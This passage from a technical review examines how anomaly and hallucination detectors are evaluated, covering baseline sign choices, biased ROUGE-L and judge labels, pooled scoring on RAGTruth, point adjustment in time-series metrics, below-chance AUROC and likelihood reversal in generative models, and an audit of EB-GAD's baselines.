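| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Under 1% |

Choosing a detector's sign on separate items gives a useless detector no advantage, because luck in the small sample does not carry over to the test. With ten items of each class, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 gets the wrong sign about one time in twenty, which lowers its AUROC by 0.02 on average. Errors are more common for weaker detectors, but a larger sample reduces them. At a true AUROC of 0.60, the error rate falls from 22% with ten items of each class to about 4% with 50.

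Setting a baseline's sign this way uses 20 labels, so a fair comparison would give the new method the same 20. How hard these labels are to get depends on how common failures are. If a model hallucinates in 30% of its answers, someone who checks answers at random will find ten hallucinations after about 33 checks. In DGraph, a network of borrowers that Xu and colleagues use, 1.3% of the labelled users are fraudulent, so finding ten would take about 770 checks. Insisting on the native direction is therefore much more reasonable for detecting fraud in DGraph than for detecting the hallucinations.

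Researchers can sometimes avoid using real labels altogether. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) tunes the competing methods on artificial data, generated with different random seeds from those used for the evaluation data. The sign of a baseline's score could be chosen the same way, although the choice would be only as reliable as the artificial failures are similar to real ones.

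### When the new method's developers have seen the benchmark

A ban on oracle flips is fair only if the new method obeys it too, which is hard, as EB-GAD shows. EB-GAD computes several scores for each member of a network and chooses among four families of scores, using cutoffs on properties such as the number of connections per member. The calculation uses no labels. But Xu and colleagues chose the cutoffs while developing the method on the same kinds of benchmark, and they do not claim the cutoffs would work elsewhere.

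Choosing between scores can matter as much as choosing a sign. On one of the Bitcoin datasets, one of EB-GAD's two basic scores has an AUROC of 0.30 and the other 0.73. On DGraph, the two scores reach 0.605 and 0.668, and the best baseline reaches 0.642. EB-GAD's general rule for choosing between its scores would have selected the lower one, but it beats the best baseline because a separate rule for sparse networks selects the higher one.

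After seeing results, Xu and colleagues also changed the rule that sets how strongly EB-GAD smooths the data over the network before computing its basic scores. The change raised EB-GAD's score on a dataset from Reddit from 0.485, which is below chance, to 0.606. It also raised the score on a dataset from the social network Weibo and slightly lowered it on one other, and the number of datasets on which EB-GAD was best or tied for best rose from seven to nine. Although the new rule uses no labels, Xu and colleagues relied on labelled results when they decided to adopt it. They did not make a similar change to the baselines that scored below chance.

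The paper discloses all this and gives the results under both rules, so readers can discount the two extra wins. Xu and colleagues also varied each cutoff by 25% and found that EB-GAD made the same choice 99.4% of the time. The exact values therefore hardly matter, but someone who had never seen these benchmarks might have written different rules.

Running baselines as published does not by itself make a comparison fair. Default settings can work poorly on data they weren't made for, and a few validation labels can correct a score's sign without the bias of an oracle flip. Supporters of the practice are right, though, that a score chosen with test labels should never be reported as an ordinary result, and that the table should include the native score when a paper claims to need no labels.

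Papers can report more than one version of a baseline. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), which tests methods for spotting sudden changes in software performance, gives three results for each method: one with default settings, one with the single setting that does best on average across all the datasets, and one with the best setting for each dataset, which it labels an upper bound. The second result also depends on the correct answers, because the setting is chosen and scored on the same datasets. Tuning on separate data would give a better estimate of what a careful user could achieve.

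## The view that the test data distort results more than the baselines do

Careful tuning cannot fix a comparison whose test data are faulty. If labels are wrong, or the metric rewards guessing, every detector's score is misleading, including the strongest baseline's. If this view is right, correcting the test without changing the methods should sharply change scores and rankings. Several teams have tried this, mostly with hallucination detectors.

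### Labels that penalise long answers

To score a hallucination detector, researchers must first decide which answers are false. Many use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, works out what share of each text the sequence makes up, and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares. Answers that score below a cutoff, often 0.3, count as hallucinations.

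*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so only one of the twelve words matches. The score is 2/(12 + 1) = 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, this happens to every correct answer of six words or more. In another example, the model answered "23 episodes" where the reference has "24 episodes", and this wrong answer scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

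Janiak and colleagues collected answers from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to about 11,600 questions from three datasets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD). They labelled each answer twice, first with ROUGE-L and then with the language model GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer's meaning with the reference. The two sets of labels could differ widely. For Mistral on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt, 7.8% of the answers were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to GPT-4o-mini.

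They then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. Perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers had the largest drop, from an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31.5%. Both percentages understate the decline because random guessing already scores 0.5. The margin above chance fell by 76%, from 0.352 to 0.084.

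The next table gives average AUROCs over the three datasets, again with no example answers in the prompt. Length-normalised entropy measures uncertainty in the token probabilities of several sampled answers. Eigenscore measures the spread of activations across sampled answers, while eRank and LogDet measure it within one answer. The last row shows a trivial baseline that gives longer answers higher scores.

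| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
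| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

All six detectors did worse on Mistral with the judge's labels than with ROUGE labels, but three did slightly better on Llama, so ROUGE does not inflate every score. It still changes the detectors' ranking, since Eigenscore beat semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE labels but did worse than it on both with the judge's.

### What answer length can and cannot do

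With ROUGE labels, answer length beat all six detectors on both models. This would be expected if the labels themselves depend on length. For example, if a model gives 100 correct and 100 false answers, and half of each group are long, length is unrelated to truth and its AUROC is 0.5. If the labelling method then counts every long correct answer as a hallucination, 100 long and 50 short answers are labelled as hallucinations, and only 50 short answers are still labelled correct. The answer labelled as a hallucination is longer in two-thirds of the pairs and ties in the rest, so the AUROC of length rises to 0.83.

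Any detector whose scores rise with length gets some of the same undeserved credit. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a bias shared by a detector and a labelling method skews AUROC rankings systematically. Janiak and colleagues also raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 just by repeating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers four times, which added no information.

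Length carries some information about correctness, because false answers tend to be longer. Under the judge's labels, with five example answers in the prompt, the best of three length measures averaged 0.751 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral. Semantic entropy averaged 0.773 and 0.732. Janiak and colleagues are right that length rivals complex detectors, but semantic entropy scored higher on both models, even though picking the best of three measures favored length.

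The usefulness of length also depends on the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked for brief answers, false answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. When they asked for detailed answers, the average lengths were almost identical, so length would have been nearly useless. Researchers therefore need to measure the length baseline on each test set rather than copy it from an earlier paper.

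### Judges have biases too

Janiak and colleagues preferred the judge because it agreed better with people. Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge's F1 against their verdicts was 0.83, and ROUGE's was 0.57. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are real failures, and recall, the share of failures flagged.) The sample concentrated on answers where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so it shows which one to trust when they disagree but not how often either is wrong overall.

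Labels made by a language model can, however, favour detectors that resemble that model. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a dataset called TRIVIA+, in which people labelled every sentence of 3,224 answers. A language model also labelled the answers, and its labels matched the human ones 74.9% of the time. One of the detectors tested was also a language-model judge, prompted with a few labelled examples. Its F1 was 0.929 with the machine-made labels but only 0.692 with the human ones. A smaller model fine-tuned on human labels scored 0.708 with the machine-made labels and 0.663 with the human ones. The prompted judge therefore led by 0.221 with machine-made labels but by only 0.029 with human ones.

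Replacing ROUGE with a judge removes much of the bias towards length but may introduce a bias towards detectors that are also judges. This is less of a worry for Janiak and colleagues' comparison, because the detectors in the table above are not judges, but it matters a great deal for papers that propose a language model as the detector.

### A rule that reads only the task type

A score can mislead even when the labels are correct, if researchers pool items that are too different. RAGTruth is a dataset of responses that models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked the hallucinations. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Models hallucinate far more often in the third task.

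Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested whether this difference alone could explain good results, using a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. On answers from Llama-2-7B, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 for ReDeEP, then the best published detector on the dataset. ReDeEP combines two internal signals, how much the model attends to the supplied documents and how much it relies on knowledge stored in training.

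ReDeEP did much worse within single tasks, scoring 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text. The last figure may be sampling noise, since it is only about 1.7 standard errors below chance.

A pooled score can exceed the score on every task because most of the pairs it compares contain answers from different tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues' results imply a test set of 150 answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and no others would flag 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 other answers (12.1%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so this rule scores (0.544 + 0.879)/2 = 0.712.

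The 226 hallucinations and 224 other answers form 50,624 pairs, but only 13,466 (27%) contain two answers from the same task. ReDeEP's three task scores average 0.55 when weighted by number of pairs, so it must have ordered roughly 80% of the cross-task pairs correctly to reach its overall score. The task-type rule scores 0.50 on same-task pairs, because they are all ties, and 0.79 on cross-task pairs. ReDeEP therefore beats the rule by about five points on same-task pairs and one point on cross-task pairs.

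A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations distinguished data-to-text prompts from the others perfectly, so the task is easy to identify from the activations, though this does not prove that ReDeEP works by recognising it. Dubanowska and colleagues blame the pooled scoring rather than the dataset, whose creators reported results for each task separately.

### Hallucinations written to order

Some datasets contain deliberately written hallucinations. For HaluEval, researchers asked ChatGPT to write false answers to pair with correct ones. These may differ in style from the errors models make by accident, so a detector can learn to recognize the style instead of the falsehood.

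Chen and colleagues' results suggest that test data can distort results. Their small model scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval after being fine-tuned on it. When fine-tuned and tested on natural errors, it scored 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Part of the gap comes from the metric, because F1 rises with the share of failures, but that cannot account for a near-perfect score. Flagging every answer would score 0.67 on HaluEval, where half the answers are false, about 0.45 on RAGTruth's questions and about 0.52 on TRIVIA+.

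The choice of dataset also changed which detector scored higher. A version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.870 on HaluEval, above a plain judge's 0.825, but only 0.342 on RAGTruth's questions, where the judge scored 0.617.

*PARALLAX* makes the broadest case against the datasets. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and 6 datasets, although it tests all 22 methods on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval, provide ready-made correct and false answers. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, models wrote answers freely and people or a judge labelled them afterwards.

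The study uses a text-similarity control to test how well wording alone identifies false answers. The control converts the false answer and the reference answer into word counts, weighting rare words more heavily, and measures how similar they are. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

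The control is meant to diagnose the dataset. It cannot serve as a detector because it uses the reference answer, and a user who had that answer would not need a detector. Even the diagnosis is indirect, because a correct answer copied from the reference will match it almost perfectly and a false one will not, whether or not a detector without the reference could tell them apart. A classifier given only the text of each answer would be a better test.

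*PARALLAX* has more direct evidence from its own detector, DRIFT, a probe trained on how activations change between layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to that dataset's questions.

The study's claim about the whole field is harder to support. If flawed datasets explain much of the reported progress, earlier detectors should score highly on them. But 13 of the 14 detectors the study took from other papers scored 0.58 or lower on HaluEval. Most of the high scores came from the study's own methods.

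The text also contradicts the main results table. According to the text, every method's AUROC on RAGTruth is between 0.43 and 0.57, and none beats chance. But the table lists 0.78 for a probe that measures how activations vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another probe, PRISM. If the test set was the 100 of 500 items that the study held out, the standard error of AUROC for a detector at chance is about 0.06. A score of 0.78 would then be more than four standard errors above chance, so either the table entry or the conclusion is wrong.

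A figure in *PARALLAX* also shows the text-similarity control scoring about 0.50 on the two datasets of freely written answers, but the table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. HaluBench may therefore contain surface clues too. This matters because the study's best evidence that supervised probes work comes from HaluBench.

Even natural, correctly labelled errors vary in how hard they are to detect. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on profiles of fictional people and varied how strongly surnames predicted facts such as birthplace. As the link grew stronger, the models made more confident errors, and every detector tested did worse. Similarly, with real models and questions, detectors were barely better than chance when the subjects of the question and the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. A detector's score on a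 benchmark therefore depends partly on how many of the errors involve such associations.

### How point adjustment rewards guessing

The clearest case of a faulty metric comes from anomaly detection in time series, such as server loads or spacecraft readings. Anomalies in such data usually last many time steps. Point adjustment, a scoring rule that became standard after 2018, credits a detector with every step of an anomaly if it flags any one of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the rationale that after one alert, a human operator can examine the data and find the rest of the anomaly.

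In a hypothetical series of 1,000 time steps, one anomaly lasts 100 steps. One detector flags 2% of all steps at random. The other works reasonably well, finding 60 of the 100 anomalous steps and raising 30 false alarms.

| | Guessing detector | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flags inside the anomaly | 2 | 60 |
| Flags outside it | 18 | 30 |
| F1 without adjustment | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| F1 with point adjustment | 0.92 | 0.87 |
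| F1 with recall adjusted but not precision | 0.18 | 0.80 |

With point adjustment, the guessing detector scores higher than the other one. Its two lucky flags become 100 correct ones, while its false alarms stay at 18. Random flags at this rate have an 87% chance of hitting a 100-step anomaly at least once, but only an 18% chance of hitting a ten-step one, so the problem is worst in datasets with long anomalies. *Navigating the Metric Maze* suggests calculating precision before the adjustment. The last row does this, which puts the two detectors back in the right order.

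The same thing happens with real benchmarks. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published methods under point adjustment, according to Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026). In Lyu's own check, on artificial labels, random scores reached an F1 of 0.891. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that random guessing can even beat the best models in some configurations. Other critics followed, including Sarfraz and colleagues in 2024, and some also criticised the quality of the datasets.

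Researchers have proposed several repairs. Kim and colleagues gave credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flagged at least a set percentage of it. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) keeps the adjustment, on the grounds that it suits how engineers handle alerts, but counts each anomaly as one event however long it lasts. It can also require the alert to come within a set delay. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a correction for chance from research on clustering:

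adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score)

When a metric is adjusted for chance, a random detector scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. For example, a random detector typically scores 0.68 on affiliation F1, a popular replacement for point adjustment. A detector with 0.80 on that metric would have an adjusted score of (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

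Lyu tested whether guessing can still score well on the replacement metrics. The main test used 250 series from an archive that Wu and Keogh compiled in 2021, each with one anomaly. A metric failed on a series if random scores reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. With one random run, no replacement metric failed on more than 11% of the series. When Lyu kept the best of 41 uninformed attempts, affiliation F1 failed on 98% and AUROC on 60%, but the area under the precision–recall curve failed on only 8%. With one short anomaly in a long series, the AUROC of random scores varies widely, so repeated attempts will eventually produce a high one. Their precision stays close to the share of anomalous steps, typically 0.34% in this archive, so repeated attempts improve it little.

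### When a better baseline would have been enough

Some of these faults in the test data are also faults in the choice of baselines. Readers could have seen the problem immediately if the papers had listed answer length, task type or random scores as baselines beside their new detectors. Dubanowska and colleagues draw the same lesson and advise researchers to compare new detectors with naive rules and simple linear probes. Király and colleagues found that only 9% of the papers they reviewed reported an uninformed baseline, which helps explain how such faults last for years.

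A trivial baseline can reveal a fault in the test data without correcting it, though. With ROUGE labels, answer length beats every detector in Janiak and colleagues' comparison, so someone who trusted the labels would conclude that length is the best detector. Only better labels show that semantic entropy is more accurate. Some other faults can't be revealed by even strong baselines. For example, a judge's preference for similar judges shows up only when people label the answers.

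If weak baselines are the main problem, a better baseline should shrink a new method's lead, whereas if the test data are, correcting them should change the lead. Lower scores alone don't show that the data distorted a comparison, because both methods' scores may fall equally. On Mistral, Eigenscore led perplexity by 0.080 with ROUGE labels and by 0.086 with the judge's labels, although both methods' scores dropped by about 0.16. On Llama, its lead of 0.048 over perplexity became a deficit of 0.039. Its lead over semantic entropy became a deficit on both models. Changing the labels therefore reversed the ranking in three of these four comparisons.

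Papers that criticize test data can have weak baselines themselves. *PARALLAX* reimplemented the detector MIND with substitute labels, and its version scored between 0.48 and 0.67 on the six datasets. The version in OpenHalDet, which trained on hallucination labels, averaged about 0.75. Supervised probes scored about 0.47 on RAGTruth in *PARALLAX*, but Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes reached 0.64 to 0.69 within each of RAGTruth's tasks, though that study used a different model and chose layers by their results. Some of the scores that *PARALLAX* attributes to the difficulty of the data may therefore reflect how it built the detectors. None of these studies varied both the baselines' tuning and the test labels, which would be necessary to separate the two explanations.

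## What a score below chance can mean

A baseline with an AUROC of 0.22 would reach 0.78 if its ranking were reversed. Researchers who blame weak baselines for much of the reported progress can therefore object that reporting 0.22 makes a useful method look worthless. Those who run baselines as published can answer that a user without labels would have got 0.22. Which side has the better case depends on why the score is low. A score can fall below 0.5 because of chance, a coding mistake, the cross-validation procedure, a confound or a real reversal in the data, and each cause calls for a different response.

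### Chance and coding mistakes

Luck is the easiest explanation to check. With 50 failures and 50 non-failures, an AUROC of 0.30 is about 3.4 standard errors below 0.5, so luck is unlikely to explain it. With only ten failures, it is at most 2.2 standard errors below, however many non-failures there are, and a large table will sometimes contain a score that low by luck. Xu and colleagues tested EB-GAD, their label-free detector for graphs, on a Facebook network with about 27 anomalous users among 1,081, which gives a standard error of 0.056. Luck could easily explain one baseline's score of 0.477 there, but another's 0.142 is more than six standard errors below chance. The ± figures in such tables usually don't measure this uncertainty, because they show how much the score varies between repeated runs on the same test items.

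If a program has a sign mistake, such as returning confidence where the evaluation expects suspicion, it will score below chance on every dataset where the method works. Running the program on a few very obvious anomalies will expose the mistake.

Other coding faults show up on only some datasets. An earlier version of EB-GAD scored 0.953 on YelpChi, a network of reviews that includes spam. Xu and colleagues later found that an intermediate step had produced the same value for every review, and the code had broken ties by position in the file. Position alone has an AUROC of 0.944, because the file's order happens to be related to the labels. When they shuffled the file, a score computed the old way fell from 0.937 to 0.603. The corrected method scores 0.717. If the file had listed the reviews in the opposite order, the same fault would probably have produced a score far below chance, and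 the high score obtained by reversing it would have looked like a real finding.

### How cross-validation can push a score below 0.5

Detectors that learn from labels face a further risk. In cross-validation, researchers train a detector on part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat with different splits until they have tested every item.

Suppose a dataset has ten failures and ten non-failures, and researchers test a detector on each item after training it on the other 19. The features are worthless, and the detector simply outputs the share of failures in its training data as its score. When the test item is a failure, 9 of the other 19 items are failures, so the score is 0.47. When it is a non-failure, 10 of the other 19 are failures, so the score is 0.53. Every failure therefore scores lower than every non-failure, and the AUROC is exactly 0. Reversing the scores would raise the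 AUROC to 1, even though the features carry no information about failure.

Real cases are milder, and neuroscientists see them when they train classifiers to decode brain scans, for example to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at. Jamalabadi and colleagues showed in 2016 that when samples are small and effects are weak, cross-validated accuracy has a lopsided distribution, with a peak somewhat above chance and a tail that reaches well below it.

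Snoek and colleagues described another cause of below-chance scores in 2019. Researchers often try to remove a confound, such as brain size, by subtracting the part of each feature that the confound predicts. If they do this on the whole dataset before splitting it, the features' overall correlation with the label can end up closer to zero than expected by chance. A feature that correlates positively with the label in the training set then tends to correlate negatively in the test set, so the classifier scores below chance. Fitting the correction on each training set alone avoids the problem.

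To check for such effects, researchers can shuffle the labels and repeat the entire procedure many times. If the shuffled runs average below 0.5, the procedure itself is pushing scores below chance. Methods that never train on labels don't need this check.

### A confound that runs the other way

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured how much a confound alone can change a score. They tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar landing in which a fault begins at step 166 of 500. One way to compute AUROC is to compare a detector's scores before and after the fault begins. They also made this comparison on landings without a fault, labelling every step from 166 onwards as anomalous.

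The scores should have been close to 0.5 because there was nothing to detect. A detector that flags rare states scored 0.376, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.267 to 0.492. Another, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories drift apart, scored 0.812. Both scores reflected differences between the early and late parts of a normal landing.

The remedy was to compare each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free landing. On this comparison, the rare-state detector averaged 0.730 across nine kinds of fault, while the trajectory detector fell from 0.901 to 0.539. Reversing the rare-state detector because of the 0.376 would have been a mistake, since the method works.

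A trained detector can similarly score below chance if it learns a confound from one dataset and is then tested on another where the confound has the opposite relationship to failure. Reversing its scores would not make it any more reliable on the next dataset.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training images

Sometimes the reversal remains after all these checks. The best-known case involves generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can assign a likelihood to any new input. An obvious way to detect anomalies with these models is to flag inputs with low likelihood.

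Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, a model that turns images into random noise through reversible steps, so the likelihood can be computed exactly. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and SVHN images 2.39. Over an image's 3,072 values, SVHN images took about 3,300 fewer bits, so Glow gave them a higher likelihood than images of the kind it was trained on. According to Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, a later test of Glow on the same pair gave an AUROC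 of 0.064.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same result with two other kinds of generative model, at every stage of Glow's training, and after averaging five Glow models, so it is not specific to one model. A sign mistake would also make a model trained on SVHN give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood, and it does not. Single-colour images had the highest likelihood of all.

Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The pixel values of the two datasets have similar means, but SVHN's vary less. As a simplified case, suppose each normal item consists of independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the anomalies are the same except that their standard deviation is 0.9. The anomalies lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so even a perfect model of the normal data gives them a higher likelihood on average. If low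 likelihood is treated as a sign of an anomaly, the AUROC is 0.47 with one number per item, about 0.28 with 30, and practically 0 with 3,072.

Kim and colleagues build on a general formula for this effect. If *P* is the distribution of normal data, *Q* that of the anomalies, and the model of *P* is perfect, then

mean log-likelihood of normal data − mean log-likelihood of anomalies = KL(*Q*‖*P*) + H(*Q*) − H(*P*)

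H is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, and KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far the anomalies' distribution departs from the normal one. The difference is negative, and the ranking tends to reverse, when the entropy of the normal data exceeds that of the anomalies by more than KL(*Q*‖*P*). Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of dimension by reducing images to fewer components. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30.

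### Whether a better model would help

Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether the problem is the model or the use of likelihood as a score. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises one explanation, which is that the region of highest density can lie outside the "typical set", where almost all of the probability is. In the simplified case with 3,072 numbers, the squares of a normal item's numbers nearly always add up to between 2,800 and 3,300. An item made entirely of zeros has the highest density but would practically never occur. On this account, raw likelihood will remain a poor baseline however well researchers train the model.

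Others attribute the reversal to the models. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that errors in estimating the distribution cause it. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports that the reversal was milder in two more flexible flows and attributes it mainly to optimisation. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) attributes it to the single-peaked distribution that most models use for their internal noise. Switching to a distribution with several peaks lowered the likelihood of SVHN. If these explanations are right, a paper that takes raw likelihoods from a poorly chosen model has a weak baseline. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* also found that a single multivariate normal distribution was highly competitive with the deep models, so it is worth including as a baseline that needs little compute.

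Le Lan and Dinh made a more fundamental objection in 2021. Even a perfect model can fail, because density depends on how the data are represented. For example, suppose normal items are numbers *x* between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*, so that larger numbers are more likely. Recording *y* = *x*³ instead loses no information, since the cube root of *y* is *x*. But the density of *y* is 2*x* divided by the slope 3*x*², which is 2/(3*x*), so larger numbers are now less likely. A likelihood detector would rank the same items in opposite orders depending on whether it used *x* or *y*. So there is no general reason to expect low likelihood to indicate an anomaly, and a paper that uses raw likelihood needs to say what representation it used.

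### Repairs to raw likelihood

Le Lan and Dinh's argument does not apply to a ratio of two densities, because a change of representation multiplies both by the same factor. Ren and colleagues proposed such a ratio in 2019. They trained a second model to capture background patterns and divided the first model's likelihood by the second's, so whatever both models capture cancels out.

The ratio works only if the second model is suitable. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested four ways of altering images for that model, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies. At normal brightness, three of them gave AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.95, but the random alteration gave 0.05. One of the first three fell from 0.947 to 0.312 when the images were 1.8 times as bright. On these two datasets, a likelihood ratio is therefore a stronger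 baseline than raw likelihood only after tuning, and even then it can fall below chance.

Serrà and colleagues found in 2020 that simple images tend to get high likelihoods, so they combined the likelihood with the image's compressed size, using an ordinary compressor such as PNG. The combined score shows whether the model needs more bits for an image than its complexity would suggest. A new detector that beats raw likelihood but not this combined score may be measuring little beyond image complexity. For the same reason, compressed size alone would be a useful trivial baseline.

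Typicality tests flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. They catch the anomaly in the simplified example above, where the squares of its numbers add up to about 2,490 instead of 3,072. They also don't require the user to know whether anomalies will be simpler or more complicated than normal data, whereas choosing to reverse the score does. Reversal would help a model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment with 1,024 components, it would reduce the AUROC of a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 from 0.992 to 0.008.

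Kim and colleagues found that raw likelihood works well on tabular data. Across 47 datasets it averaged 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared, and it also beat a typicality test. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where it scored 0.465 and 8of the 13 other methods also fell below 0.5. It also worked on most of the ten sets of features that pretrained networks extracted from images and text, reaching 0.953 on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues gave each method the single setting with the best average test score, so all the averages on tabular data are somewhat optimistic.

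Raw likelihood is thus a strong baseline for tables and many extracted features, but a very weak one for raw pixels when the anomalies are simpler than the normal images. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found this reversal in speech-synthesis models, where other measures taken from the models detected mispronounced sounds better than likelihood did. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that the usual fixes still reduce a model to one or a few numbers. Its method compares the likelihoods at many points inside the model, for whole batches of inputs.

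### The EB-GAD audit

Xu and colleagues tested baselines on Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions, and Elliptic++, which adds more features to the same network. Elliptic has 46,564 labeled transactions, of which 9.8% are illicit. Several baselines scored far below chance on both datasets, so Xu and colleagues reran two of them, Deep Isolation Forest and DiffGAD, and published results for both the original and the reversed scores. Deep Isolation Forest scores items by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, and DiffGAD uses a diffusion model to reconstruct them.

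| Dataset | Baseline | Native AUROC | Reversed AUROC | Mean score, licit | Mean score, illicit | EB-GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic | Deep Isolation Forest | 0.221 | 0.779 | 0.335 | 0.303 | 0.745 |
| Elliptic++ | Deep Isolation Forest | 0.226 | 0.774 | 0.334 | 0.303 | 0.725 |
| Elliptic | DiffGAD | 0.271 | 0.729 | 20.90 | 13.31 | 0.745 |
| Elliptic++ | DiffGAD | 0.279 | 0.721 | 967.09 | 417.67 | 0.725 |

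Sampling error cannot explain these figures. The standard error on Elliptic is about 0.0045, so Deep Isolation Forest scores about 60 standard errors below 0.5. The true uncertainty is larger because linked transactions aren't independent, but it isn't nearly large enough to explain the gap.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the scores are anti-correlated with the labels, because licit transactions have higher average scores than illicit ones. This adds little evidence beyond the AUROC, since a sign mistake would produce the same averages. Two other results in the paper are better evidence against a sign mistake. Deep Isolation Forest scored 0.771 in its native direction on a network of Amazon reviewers, and six baselines from several codebases fell below chance on Elliptic. So the cause is probably in the data. Illicit transactions in Elliptic seem to look more ordinary than licit ones, perhaps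 because criminals try to avoid attention or because legitimate businesses make the strangest payments.

On Elliptic++, EB-GAD's two basic scores reach 0.302 and 0.725. The first measures how far a transaction departs from what the network predicts, and the second divides that by the overall size of the departure. Illicit transactions may depart less from the norm, much as SVHN sits inside CIFAR-10, which would explain the gap. On Elliptic, however, the undivided score reaches 0.583, so size cannot fully explain the results.

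The audit is also incomplete. It omits three baselines with even lower scores on Elliptic: DOMINANT (0.112), CONAD (0.113) and AnomalyDAE (0.142). Reversed, they would score between 0.858 and 0.888, ahead of EB-GAD's 0.745. DiffGAD's result on Elliptic++ is also unstable. Its score of 0.184 in the main results table would become 0.816 if reversed and beat EB-GAD, but the rerun's 0.721 falls just short. On the other nine datasets, no reversed baseline would overtake EB-GAD.

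So the audit supports only the claim that EB-GAD gave the better ranking on these two datasets when every baseline kept its native direction. It does not show that EB-GAD extracts more information about fraud than older methods, because on Elliptic at least four of them have a stronger signal in the wrong direction.

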